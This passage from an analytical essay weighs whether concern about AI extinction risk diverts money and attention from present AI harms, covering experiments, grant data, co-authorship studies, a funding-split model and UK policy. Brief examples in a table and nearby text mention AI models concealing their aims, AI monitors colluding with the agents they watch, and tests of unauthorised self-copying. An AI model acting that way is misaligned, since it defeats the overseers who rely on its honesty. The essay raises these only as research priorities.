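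One group of participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. In Study 2, they judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they answered all three questions.

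For the existential headlines, an effect of 0.28 on a five-point scale is what we would see if 28 people in every 100 moved up one point and nobody else changed.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
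| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The P values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 effects were zero, we would still expect three or four P values to fall below the usual limit of 0.05 by chance.

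The headlines had the expected effect on people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they raised it. Participants in Study 3 considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took "existential" literally.

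The −0.42 effect in Study 2 deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. It is the largest effect in the table, it is in the direction the distraction hypothesis predicts, and it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance by only 0.001. It also makes psychological sense, because a person who has just read about the end of humanity may still expect AI to cause job losses but think those losses matter less.

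Study 3 was designed partly to check such results, and it found a small effect in the opposite direction. It had more participants than Study 2 and a better measure, because each participant rated every statement about immediate risks instead of one chosen at random. Weighted by number of participants, the two results average about −0.09 on a ten-point scale, which is close to zero. So the headlines probably didn't reduce concern by much, if at all. Hoes and Gilardi's more careful statement that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is better than the flat denial in their title.

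They tested a single exposure to five headlines. The public saw much more coverage in September 2026, when Hubinger's post alone got more than 37 million views and the subject stayed in the news for weeks. Repeated exposure might have an effect that a single exposure doesn't. The effect might also wear off as people get used to hearing about the end of the world.

More importantly, participants can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget between them. Suppose a government has ten civil servants working on AI and discrimination and moves four of them to a new unit on loss of control. Public concern about discrimination could stay the same, and most people would never hear about the move. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which come closer to making a choice,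 but they based their test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Even a forced choice by members of the public wouldn't show what a grants committee or a doctoral student would do.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had argued alongside Lazar and Howard in 2023 for putting present risks first, welcomed the study and said he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He treated the effect on individual opinions and the effect on groups that lobby for policies as separate worries, and thought the evidence had gone against both. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. A prominent critic's change of mind is some evidence against the distraction argument, but his view of the lobbying is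 an informed impression rather than a measurement.

### Laws, searches and grants after 2023

Grunewald looked outside the laboratory for signs that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. In late 2023 he compared events before and after that spring's warnings about extinction. He works in AI governance and places himself nearer to the existential-risk side. He considered each piece of his evidence weak on its own.

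Biden's order was his main example from policy, because it dealt with present harms at length just when extinction had become a respectable subject. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, and doesn't show how much time a committee will spend on it.

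The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is evidence for the opposite view. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with present harms. This is a sensible reason for choosing the topics of one meeting. It would be less convincing if organisers gave it for every new meeting and the existing processes got no extra staff.

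Grunewald used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how much, if at all, interest in existential risk affects interest in present harms. He assumed that interest in AI as a whole affects both. He expressed his estimate in standard deviations, a unit based on how much searches for a topic usually vary.

Most of the effects were too small to tell apart from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.49). Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 (0.10 to 0.44), and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 (0.02 to 0.24). The fall in copyright searches is the best sign of distraction in the data.

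These estimates are causal only if nothing besides overall interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which is very unlikely. News coverage of existential risk peaked in spring 2023, and several groups of novelists sued OpenAI over copyright that summer and autumn. Searches about copyright would therefore have been low while searches about extinction were high, and the reverse a few months later, even if neither subject affected the other. The same problem could just as easily hide real distraction, so the positive estimates are no more trustworthy. Over the whole period, searches for copyright rose by more than a standard deviation, as they would if the lawsuits had affected them more than the talk of extinction did.

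Meredith Whittaker, Narayanan and the linguist Emily Bender, all critics of the idea that AI threatens human extinction, gained Twitter followers faster around the time existential risk was in the news or soon afterwards. But people may have followed them for the argument about extinction, so their new followers weren't necessarily paying attention to present harms such as biased hiring software.

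Grant figures are closer to the evidence a funder needs. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million for five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million for three, so the yearly rate rose from about $110,000 to $440,000. Gebru's own organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, went from a grant of $1 million over three years to one of $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, without saying over how long. The worst case, in which money for AI ethics dried up as soon as people started talking about extinction, clearly didn't happen in 2023.

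Both trends seem to have continued. In October 2025 ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced $500 million over five years to give people more say in how AI affects areas such as work, education and democracy. That autumn Newsom signed two laws that California's legislature had passed that year. One requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The other, signed two weeks later, requires companies offering companion chatbots to protect children and to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

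But growth alone can't rule out displacement. Suppose funders spent $100 million a year on present harms before a scare and $120 million afterwards. If they would have spent $150 million without it, the scare took $30 million a year from work on present harms, even if every organisation in the field received more money than before. AI became much more important after ChatGPT, so we should expect spending on all its problems to have risen. Foundations' announcements are weaker evidence still, because they may include money the foundations already planned to spend.

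Grunewald came to think that people should argue about the size of the risks instead of about distraction. Someone who believes AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone will welcome money moving to prevention and won't call it a distraction, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million will object. Grunewald is right that evidence of displacement can't settle who has the better priorities. That evidence would still be useful to both sides, because a funder who wants to start a programme on existential risk ought to know what resources it will take from other work.

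### Evidence that would show real displacement

A convincing study would follow budgets, hiring and legislative time from before a sudden shift in attention until well after it. It would also need a comparison group that the shift affected less. Two such shifts have occurred, in spring 2023 and in September 2026.

| Resource | What to record | Possible sign of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Grants by topic, and where the money for each new programme came from | Funders that start work on existential risk cut present harms compared with similar funders |
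| Hiring | Job advertisements, fellowships, doctoral topics and moves between fields | Regulators or universities fill new posts on loss of control by leaving posts on discrimination empty |
| Legislative time | Hours of hearings, staff assigned, and bills that reach a vote | Bills on present harms wait longer after a bill on catastrophic risk joins the queue |

Suppose that after September 2026 five foundations start programmes on existential risk and five similar ones don't. Each group had been spending $20 million a year on present harms. By 2028 the first group spends $22 million and the second $27 million. The first group's spending on present harms grew, but by $5 million less than the second group's, so the best estimate is that the new programmes displaced $5 million a year. If the programmes cost $10 million a year, half of that came from present harms and the rest from elsewhere,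 perhaps from new donors or from grants unrelated to AI.

The estimate would be wrong if the first five foundations had already been losing interest in present harms, so researchers would need several years of earlier budgets to check whether spending in the two groups had followed the same trend. They would also have to define their categories before looking at the results. A test that finds poisoned training data might count as work on existential risk, present harms or both, and researchers who classified such projects afterwards could produce almost any answer. The sensible rule is to count a project under both headings when its budget supports both, and to report the overlap separately.

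Checking whether existential risk draws researchers away from present harms would require records of individual careers. If a university hires three people to study AI takeover, it matters a great deal whether they used to work on privacy or on something like particle physics. A survey asking new doctoral students which topics they had seriously considered, and why they dropped the others, would cost little. Students' reasons aren't always reliable, but if many dropped a topic because they couldn't find a supervisor or a scholarship, it would be worth investigating.

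A researcher could start with published legislative records and count the hours that California committees spent on each kind of AI bill before and after the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk. They could then compare the results with the same count in a state that had no such bill. The comparison would be more informative if it included what happened to other technology bills, since a long debate on AI might mainly have delayed rules on social media.

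The effects of the latest scare about existential risk will take time to appear, because foundations often plan grants a year or more ahead and doctoral students take several years to finish. A foundation that wants an answer by 2028 should record its starting point now, including which applications it rejects and why. If good proposals on present harms start losing to proposals on existential risk, the foundation will see the change in its rejections long before it sees it in the total budget.

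## Dividing money and researchers between the two

A foundation that records its rejections can see which other projects it turned down to fund a programme on existential risk, but it still has to decide how large that programme should be. The decision is easier if some projects reduce both present harm and existential risk, because grants to them count towards both aims. A funder should look for these projects first and then divide the rest of the money.

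### How far apart the two fields are

Most people who could propose a joint project know only one of the fields well. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the fields are by looking at who writes papers with whom. They took 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that weren't mainly about either field, which left 6,442.

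Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. They labelled each author the same way, by adding up the matches in all of that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

If authors from two sides of similar size paired at random, only about half of collaborations would stay within one side, so the gap looks real. But 51% of these authors were mixed, which makes the 83.1% within-side figure hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. By their definitions, a pure safety author can't share a paper with a pure ethics author, because the shared paper would make at least one of them mixed.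 The other 16.9% of collaborations must therefore involve mixed authors. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) fit the total if the study assigned each mixed author to one side. In that case, the study shows a milder result, that people mostly write with others who lean the same way.

In a test on 225 papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also matched 41% and 56% of the papers they should have excluded. The language model corrected many of these errors, and it agreed with two human checkers on 91% and 94% of a sample of 120 decisions. But it decided only whether a paper stayed in the study. Keywords alone determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics. Because "transparency" was an ethics keyword and "interpretability" was a safety one, a researcher who used both words for the same idea would seem to be working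 in both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two communities. When the community labels were assigned at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. A funder shouldn't conclude from the 58.0% that supporting a few well-connected professors would join the fields.

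Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, checked instead whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers discuss each other's field. Kasirzadeh had already argued that social harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, so she had some reason to want the fields closer together. The study covers 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything published at the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they collected 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

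A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously the paper engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it combined ideas from both. Of the 3,536 papers with a full text, 95.4% scored low on both. Of the remaining 163, 72 combined topics from the two fields without discussing the other field's positions, 59 tried to connect the fields, and 32 attacked the other field. Attacks were more common in ethics papers (1.48%, against 0.34% in safety), and attempts to connect the fields were more common in safety papers (2.14%, against 1.19% in ethics).

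The 95.4% figure is less bad than it sounds. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mention the other field, mostly in passing, and many researchers have no reason to do more. For example, someone who measures whether a hospital's model makes inaccurate predictions about asthma patients doesn't need to discuss AI takeover.

The scoring is also shaky. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher figures aren't an independent check. Only 100 of the 272 came from the more than 3,300 papers that the model had first classed as disengaged,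 and the unchecked papers in that group could include some joint work.

The two studies suggest that a funder who waits for joint proposals will receive very few, and would do better to publish a call for them. But neither study shows that the separation does harm, or that joint projects achieve more than specialised ones.

### Problems that serve both aims

Despite the separation, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study several of the same problems, including how to explain what a model does, how to test it, where its training data came from and how to stop people from misusing it. They recommend five areas for joint work. The examples in this table illustrate how each area could matter to both sides.

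| Area | Present harm | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| What tests really measure | A medical chatbot passes its safety test but misleads patients | A company fails to notice that a model conceals its aims |
| Safeguards that conflict | A filter for abuse blocks messages from the people it should protect | A privacy rule deletes the records that would reveal a plot by AI agents |
| Open models | Fraudsters remove a model's safeguards | A small group does the same with a model that can design pathogens |
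| Many AI systems together | Shopping agents built on one model share a flaw | AI monitors collude with the agents they watch |
| Public oversight and races | A company releases an unreliable product to beat a rival | Two countries skip safety checks on superintelligence |

Testing has the broadest support. About three-quarters of the 163 papers raise doubts about what safety claims can establish, and the proportion is nearly the same in both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who studied probes, small programs that examine a model's internal computations to tell whether it treats a sentence as true. They found that a probe might instead be detecting another feature of the sentence, such as whether it contains a negation. A company that relied on such a probe could wrongly clear a chatbot that misleads patients today or a future model with hidden aims, so research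 on catching faulty probes would help with both.

Research on conflicting safeguards is useful because a safeguard against one harm can worsen another. Laura Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic language in models can make them more biased against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would count such a method as a success. Finding the conflict requires testing the same safeguard for both effects, and neither field has much reason to fund the other's half of the test.

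Research on many AI systems acting together might be the most neglected of the five, since only six of the 163 papers address it. That count leaves out researchers who study the subject within a single field, so a funder should look for them before assuming it is neglected.

A larger gap is in technical security. None of the 59 papers that try to connect the fields covers resistance to attacks, although a fifth of the papers that don't engage with the other field do. Research on limiting what AI agents can do seemed the most likely kind of security work to lower existential risk, yet people who think about both fields rarely discuss it and focus mostly on values and governance.

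Research on a topic that interests both groups doesn't necessarily serve both groups' goals. Ethics researchers study explanations partly so that people refused a loan by software can find out why and challenge the decision. Safety researchers study the inner workings of models to see whether a model is planning something its makers don't want. Both groups might describe their work as making AI understandable, but a clearer explanation of a loan refusal won't help anyone detect a scheming model. A joint proposal should therefore face the same questions as a security project, and should name both someone being harmed now and a step towards catastrophe that the project would interrupt.

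Roytburg and Miller suggest shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat groups of people fairly. This is a good idea as long as the two results are reported separately. If the benchmark averaged them, a very secure but quite unfair model could still get a decent score.

### Splitting the rest

Most projects will serve mainly one aim. How much to give each aim depends partly on diminishing returns. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, applied here to funding, each doubling of a field's money adds the same amount of value.

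Suppose that all funders together spend 100 units on existential risk and 20 on near-term risks, and that one funder has 40 new units. This funder gives existential work a weight of 3 and near-term work a weight of 1:

value = 3 × ln(existential funding) + 1 × ln(near-term funding)

The weight of 3 means that doubling the money for existential risk would do three times as much good as doubling the money for near-term risks, not that each unit does three times as much good. One more unit of existential work adds about 3/100, or 0.03, while one more unit of near-term work adds about 1/20, or 0.05. The first new money should therefore go to near-term work, even though the funder gives existential work three times the weight.

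Near-term work's advantage shrinks as its funding grows, and disappears at about 33 units, where another unit would add about 0.03 (1/33) in either place. From then on, the funder should give three units to existential work for each one to near-term work. When the 40 units run out, the funder has given 20 to each, which brings existential work to 120 and near-term work to 40. Another unit would then add 0.025 in either place.

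Different weights give different answers:

| Weight of existential work | New units for existential work | New units for near-term work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 7 | 33 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 33 | 7 |
| 7 or more | 40 | 0 |

A funder who values trillions of future people as much as people alive today, and thinks research can noticeably lower the risk of extinction, could easily give existential work a weight of 1,000. Existential work would then get every new unit until its funding reached 20,000. Diminishing returns help settle disputes between people whose weights differ moderately, but they won't lead a committed longtermist to fund near-term work such as better court software.

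The answer depends just as much on what others already spend. If near-term work also had 100 units at the start, a funder with a weight of 3 should give all 40 to existential work. Nobody has a reliable figure for spending in either field, partly because people can't agree on which projects to count. A funder should at least ask the other large funders what they plan to support next year.

Moderate mistakes in the split don't reduce the gain much. With a weight of 3, dividing the 40 units 30 to 10 gives about 96% of the best possible gain. Giving everything to existential work achieves 81%, and giving it all to near-term work achieves 89%. So months spent deciding whether the weight is 3 or 3.5 would be better spent choosing good projects, because one grant can easily achieve several times as much as another in the same field.

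After the even split in the example, a specialised project adds 0.025 per unit. A joint project that is half as effective on each side adds 0.0125 to each, for the same total, so it deserves priority only if it does better than that. A project that makes a small contribution to each aim may be a worse choice than two specialised grants.

### Who is making the choice

A foundation can move money between fields fairly easily, so the calculation is more useful to it than to most others. Its main difficulty is that other foundations may be doing the same calculation. Suppose five funders each have 40 units and a weight of 3, and none tells the others its plans. Each gives 20 units to existential work and 20 to near-term work, so each field gets 100. The best split of the 200 new units would have been 140 for existential work and 60 for near-term work. The funders could avoid this by sharing their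 plans before making grants.

A shortage of good researchers can also limit what money achieves. If a funder sets aside 20 units for research on existential risk but finds good teams for only eight, giving the other 12 to weaker teams will probably achieve little. The funder could instead spend some of the money on training researchers or save it for the following year. The same applies to near-term work. For example, a study of police surveillance may need a lawyer who knows the local courts and can persuade frightened people to talk.

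Unlike foundations, government institutes can test models before release, receive secret intelligence and involve ministers when something goes wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute, according to its *Our Research Agenda*, looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and that a government-backed body is best placed to reduce. The industry group techUK, in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), adds that the institute concentrates on research that universities and companies can't or don't do.

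Those rules make sense for an organisation with unusual access. A university that copied its list of topics could do poorly, because it might never see an unreleased model. An institute should therefore give less weight than a foundation does to total spending in each field, and more to its own advantages over others.

A researcher has only one career and can't divide it into many small parts. Someone who spends alternate months on each field may never become expert in either. A researcher also doesn't need to balance the two fields alone, because thousands of other people are choosing between them too.

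If funders have divided the money well, another unit of work does equal good in both fields, and researchers should go where they are most productive. If the money is still at 100 and 20, a unit of near-term work does about 1.7 times as much good under a weight of 3, so a researcher should choose existential work only if they would get more than 1.7 times as much done there. A statistician who has examined court software for ten years probably wouldn't, but someone who has spent those years studying the internal computations of models might.

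Changing fields also takes time. If retraining takes two years and the decisive point has the higher yearly hazard used earlier, 0.3, it has a 45% chance of arriving before the researcher starts. An experienced researcher who expects superintelligence soon may do better to work on the part of existential risk that fits their present skills. The court statistician, for example, could study whether tests of dangerous abilities are reliable, which needs much the same training.

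Uncertainty about the weights affects the three differently. A foundation can average over the possible weights, but the result depends on which kind of work it is unsure about. Suppose it thinks existential work matters either as much as near-term work or five times as much, with equal probability. If it is unsure how much existential work achieves, the existential weight is 1 or 5, which averages 3, and the split stays at 20 and 20. If it is unsure how much near-term work achieves, the existential weight should stay at 1 while the near-term weight is 1 or 0.2, which averages 0.6, and all 40 units should go to near-term work.

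People usually know less about what existential research achieves, so the first calculation is normally the right one. But extreme guesses can change its result a lot. If the weight has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 100, the average is almost 11, which is enough to send all the money to existential work. A foundation that gets such a result should examine where the 100 came from before it makes any grants.

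An institute can reduce its uncertainty by running small tests, such as a six-month trial of a new method on several models. A researcher can do the same by briefly visiting another laboratory. Both take much less time and money than reorganising a department or abandoning a career and then finding out that it was a mistake.

### What institutions have chosen

Britain's institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that it dealt with AI-designed weapons and the loss of control of a superintelligence, and partly with misinformation and bias. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would get a new team on criminal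 misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which wasn't quite true if Meyer is right about the earlier remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, saw a turn towards military and security uses of AI that carry serious risks of their own. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", pointing out that "security" usually suggests an attacker, whereas "safety" also covers things that are faulty in themselves.

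That last fear hasn't come true so far. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The research agenda that followed in May devotes a programme to autonomous systems, including tests of whether a model could copy itself across the internet without permission. The agenda also covers cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, manipulation of people and effects on society.

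The change removed one present harm, bias, from the institute's work, added more work on another, crime, and kept loss of control. It therefore didn't shift the institute's focus between existential risk and present harms. What remained depended on severity and national security, and it mattered little whether a harm was present or future.

Kyle defended dropping bias on the grounds of division of labour. He wrote that his department supported work on discrimination through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This is a reasonable way to organise a government, since the people who test models for hacking ability aren't necessarily good at finding discrimination in job applications. But it protects work on bias only if the other programmes have enough money and survive the next spending review. Comparing their budgets before and after February 2025 would show whether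 that work lost funding after the change.

The institute's third rule also gives some support to the critics. Officials use software to help decide who receives benefits or which cases to investigate, and outsiders often can't get the records they would need to check that software for bias. Research that only a government can do therefore includes some research on bias. Somebody with access has to do it, though it might be better to give the job to an auditor that doesn't answer to the ministers whose software it examines.

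More recently, British ministers have addressed present and future risks in a single package of measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published in October, describes pilots in which AI helped find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computers. It also announces preparations for major incidents with AI agents, possible rules for reporting near misses, and support for checking companies' claims about how they build and test AI. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which should make it easier to connect its research to emergency planning.

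On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. That is a good reason to fund research on better methods, but it doesn't settle how many people ministers should move from cyber defence to do it.

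AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how algorithms affect people, emphasises near-term risks. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI carries long-term risks but reject making superintelligence the sole focus. They want tools for judging how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights, and research on how chatbots behave in particular places. For example, AlgorithmWatch's own tests during German and Swiss elections showed that safeguards against misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates. The organisation's journalists also investigate data centres, discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI.

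Their main objection to longtermism is that it multiplies a speculative probability by an almost unlimited number of future people, so the result outweighs any present harm. In the funding example, this is the objection to a weight of 1,000. They also think a benefit elsewhere can't cancel a violation of someone's rights, so they would reject assigning the violation a numerical weight at all.

A funder who shares that view can reserve some money for rights before doing any calculation. Reserving 15 of the 40 units for near-term work makes no difference at a weight of 3, because near-term work would get 20 anyway. At a weight of 10, it raises near-term work's share from 0 to 15 units. Even with a reserve, someone has to choose among near-term projects. AlgorithmWatch itself has to decide whether its next investigation will be about elections or data centres, and presumably considers how many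 people each would help.

Loi and colleagues argue less convincingly that longtermism focuses on risks that don't threaten companies' business. A coordinated pause like the one Anthropic called for in June would threaten it a great deal. They also complain that longtermist work receives "outsized resources", citing $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, but they give no total for work on present harms. A month later, ten foundations promised $500 million to give people a say over AI, so the $336 million alone doesn't show that longtermist work receives an outsized amount, although the two sums cover different periods and kinds of work.

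It makes sense for AlgorithmWatch to specialise in near-term risks even if existential risk deserves more money overall. Its staff know how to investigate discrimination and elections, and few safety laboratories could replace them. The organisation would probably achieve less if it hired three people to work on superintelligence. But its reasons for specialising don't show that a large foundation should do the same.

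International bodies have mostly avoided ranking existential and near-term risks. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from a 2025 conference, sorts technical work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. A test for hidden loyalties in an AI system would fit under the first heading whether the buyer was a bank or an army. This grouping makes shared problems easier to see, but a funder who treated it as complete would miss the lawyers and investigators who work on state misuse.

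The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also covers both kinds of risk, from misleading answers to loss of control. Roytburg and Miller accused the 2025 edition of largely neglecting bias and fairness, which seems harsh, since that edition had a section on bias. The report reviews evidence and doesn't recommend budgets. Funders can use it to check whether they have overlooked a risk, but the number of pages on a risk doesn't show how much money it needs.

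### Common mistakes

The good a project does depends on both the size of the risk and how much the project would reduce it, as the comparison of expected lives saved showed. Some funders rank risks by size and give most of their money to the largest, but the best projects on that risk may already be funded. In the funding example, a foundation that gave all 40 units to existential work because it had the highest weight would lose about a fifth of the good it could have done.

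Relabelling is harder to spot. A company that improves its product by training its chatbot to follow instructions more accurately may also report the cost as safety research. Critics call a related practice "safetywashing". If 40 of the 100 units that seem to go to existential work are really spent on product development, the true total is 60, and the best split of the new money is 30 to existential work and 10 to near-term work, instead of 20 to each. False labels can therefore reduce a field's funding, because outside funders think it already has plenty. The same problem affects near-term work when a company counts fixing an embarrassing image generator as fairness research.

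Before counting a company's project as safety research, a funder can ask whether the company would have paid for it if nobody had been worried about harm. The funder can also check what else improved. If a new model gains ten points on a safety test and ten points on a general exam, the developers may only have made it more capable.

Projects that address both kinds of risk are easy to count twice. If a foundation spends five units on testing methods and lists them under both headings, it will seem to have spent ten unless it reports the overlap separately.

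Finally, the best division can change from one year to the next. After the even split, existential work has 120 units and near-term work has 40. If the same funder gets another 40 units the next year and nothing else has changed, the best division is 30 for existential work and 10 for near-term work. The even split was right only while near-term work was so short of money, and a foundation that made it permanent would soon spend too much on near-term risks by its own standards.
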